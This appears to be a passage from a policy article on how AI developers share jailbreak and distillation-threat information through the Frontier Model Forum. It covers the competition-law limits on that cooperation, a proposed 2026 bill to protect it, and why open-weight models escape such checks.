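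AI developers share information with each other mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under a March 2025 agreement, members share jailbreaks, information about possible attackers and technical signs of an attack, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies that aren't members. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the Forum to share information on distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

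Companies can compare some records without revealing them. Each company converts a payment card number or a prompt into a hash, a short code that is always the same for the same input, and they look for matching codes. This works for reused cards but works badly for prompts, because changing one word produces a completely different code.

Competition law limits how far rivals can cooperate. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. A bill introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 would protect companies that share information or help each other against listed AI security risks. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks, and notify the Department of Justice before jointly delaying a model.

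People who had helped develop the proposal made the case for the bill in Just Security. They present fear of competition law as a central reason companies don't cooperate more. Meserole's testimony supports them, but a company that doesn't want to help its rivals can also use its lawyers' advice as an excuse. Congress set an encouraging precedent in 2015, when it passed a similar protection for cybersecurity information after official guidance alone had left companies uncertain.

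The bill covers distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, and help with weapons and serious cyberattacks. It doesn't cover ordinary fraud, so it would probably not protect companies that compared records to find a network of fake dating apps. A shared blacklist also needs an appeal process, since one company's mistake could make a customer lose access to all of them.

### Models that nobody monitors

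None of these measures applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers without a provider seeing the requests. Identity checks therefore matter only for capabilities that open models don't yet have.

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. If the estimate holds, strict checks on a new hacking model would keep its abilities from most criminals for about half a year. Software companies can fix many vulnerabilities in that time, but hospitals and factories often run equipment that won't be updated that soon.
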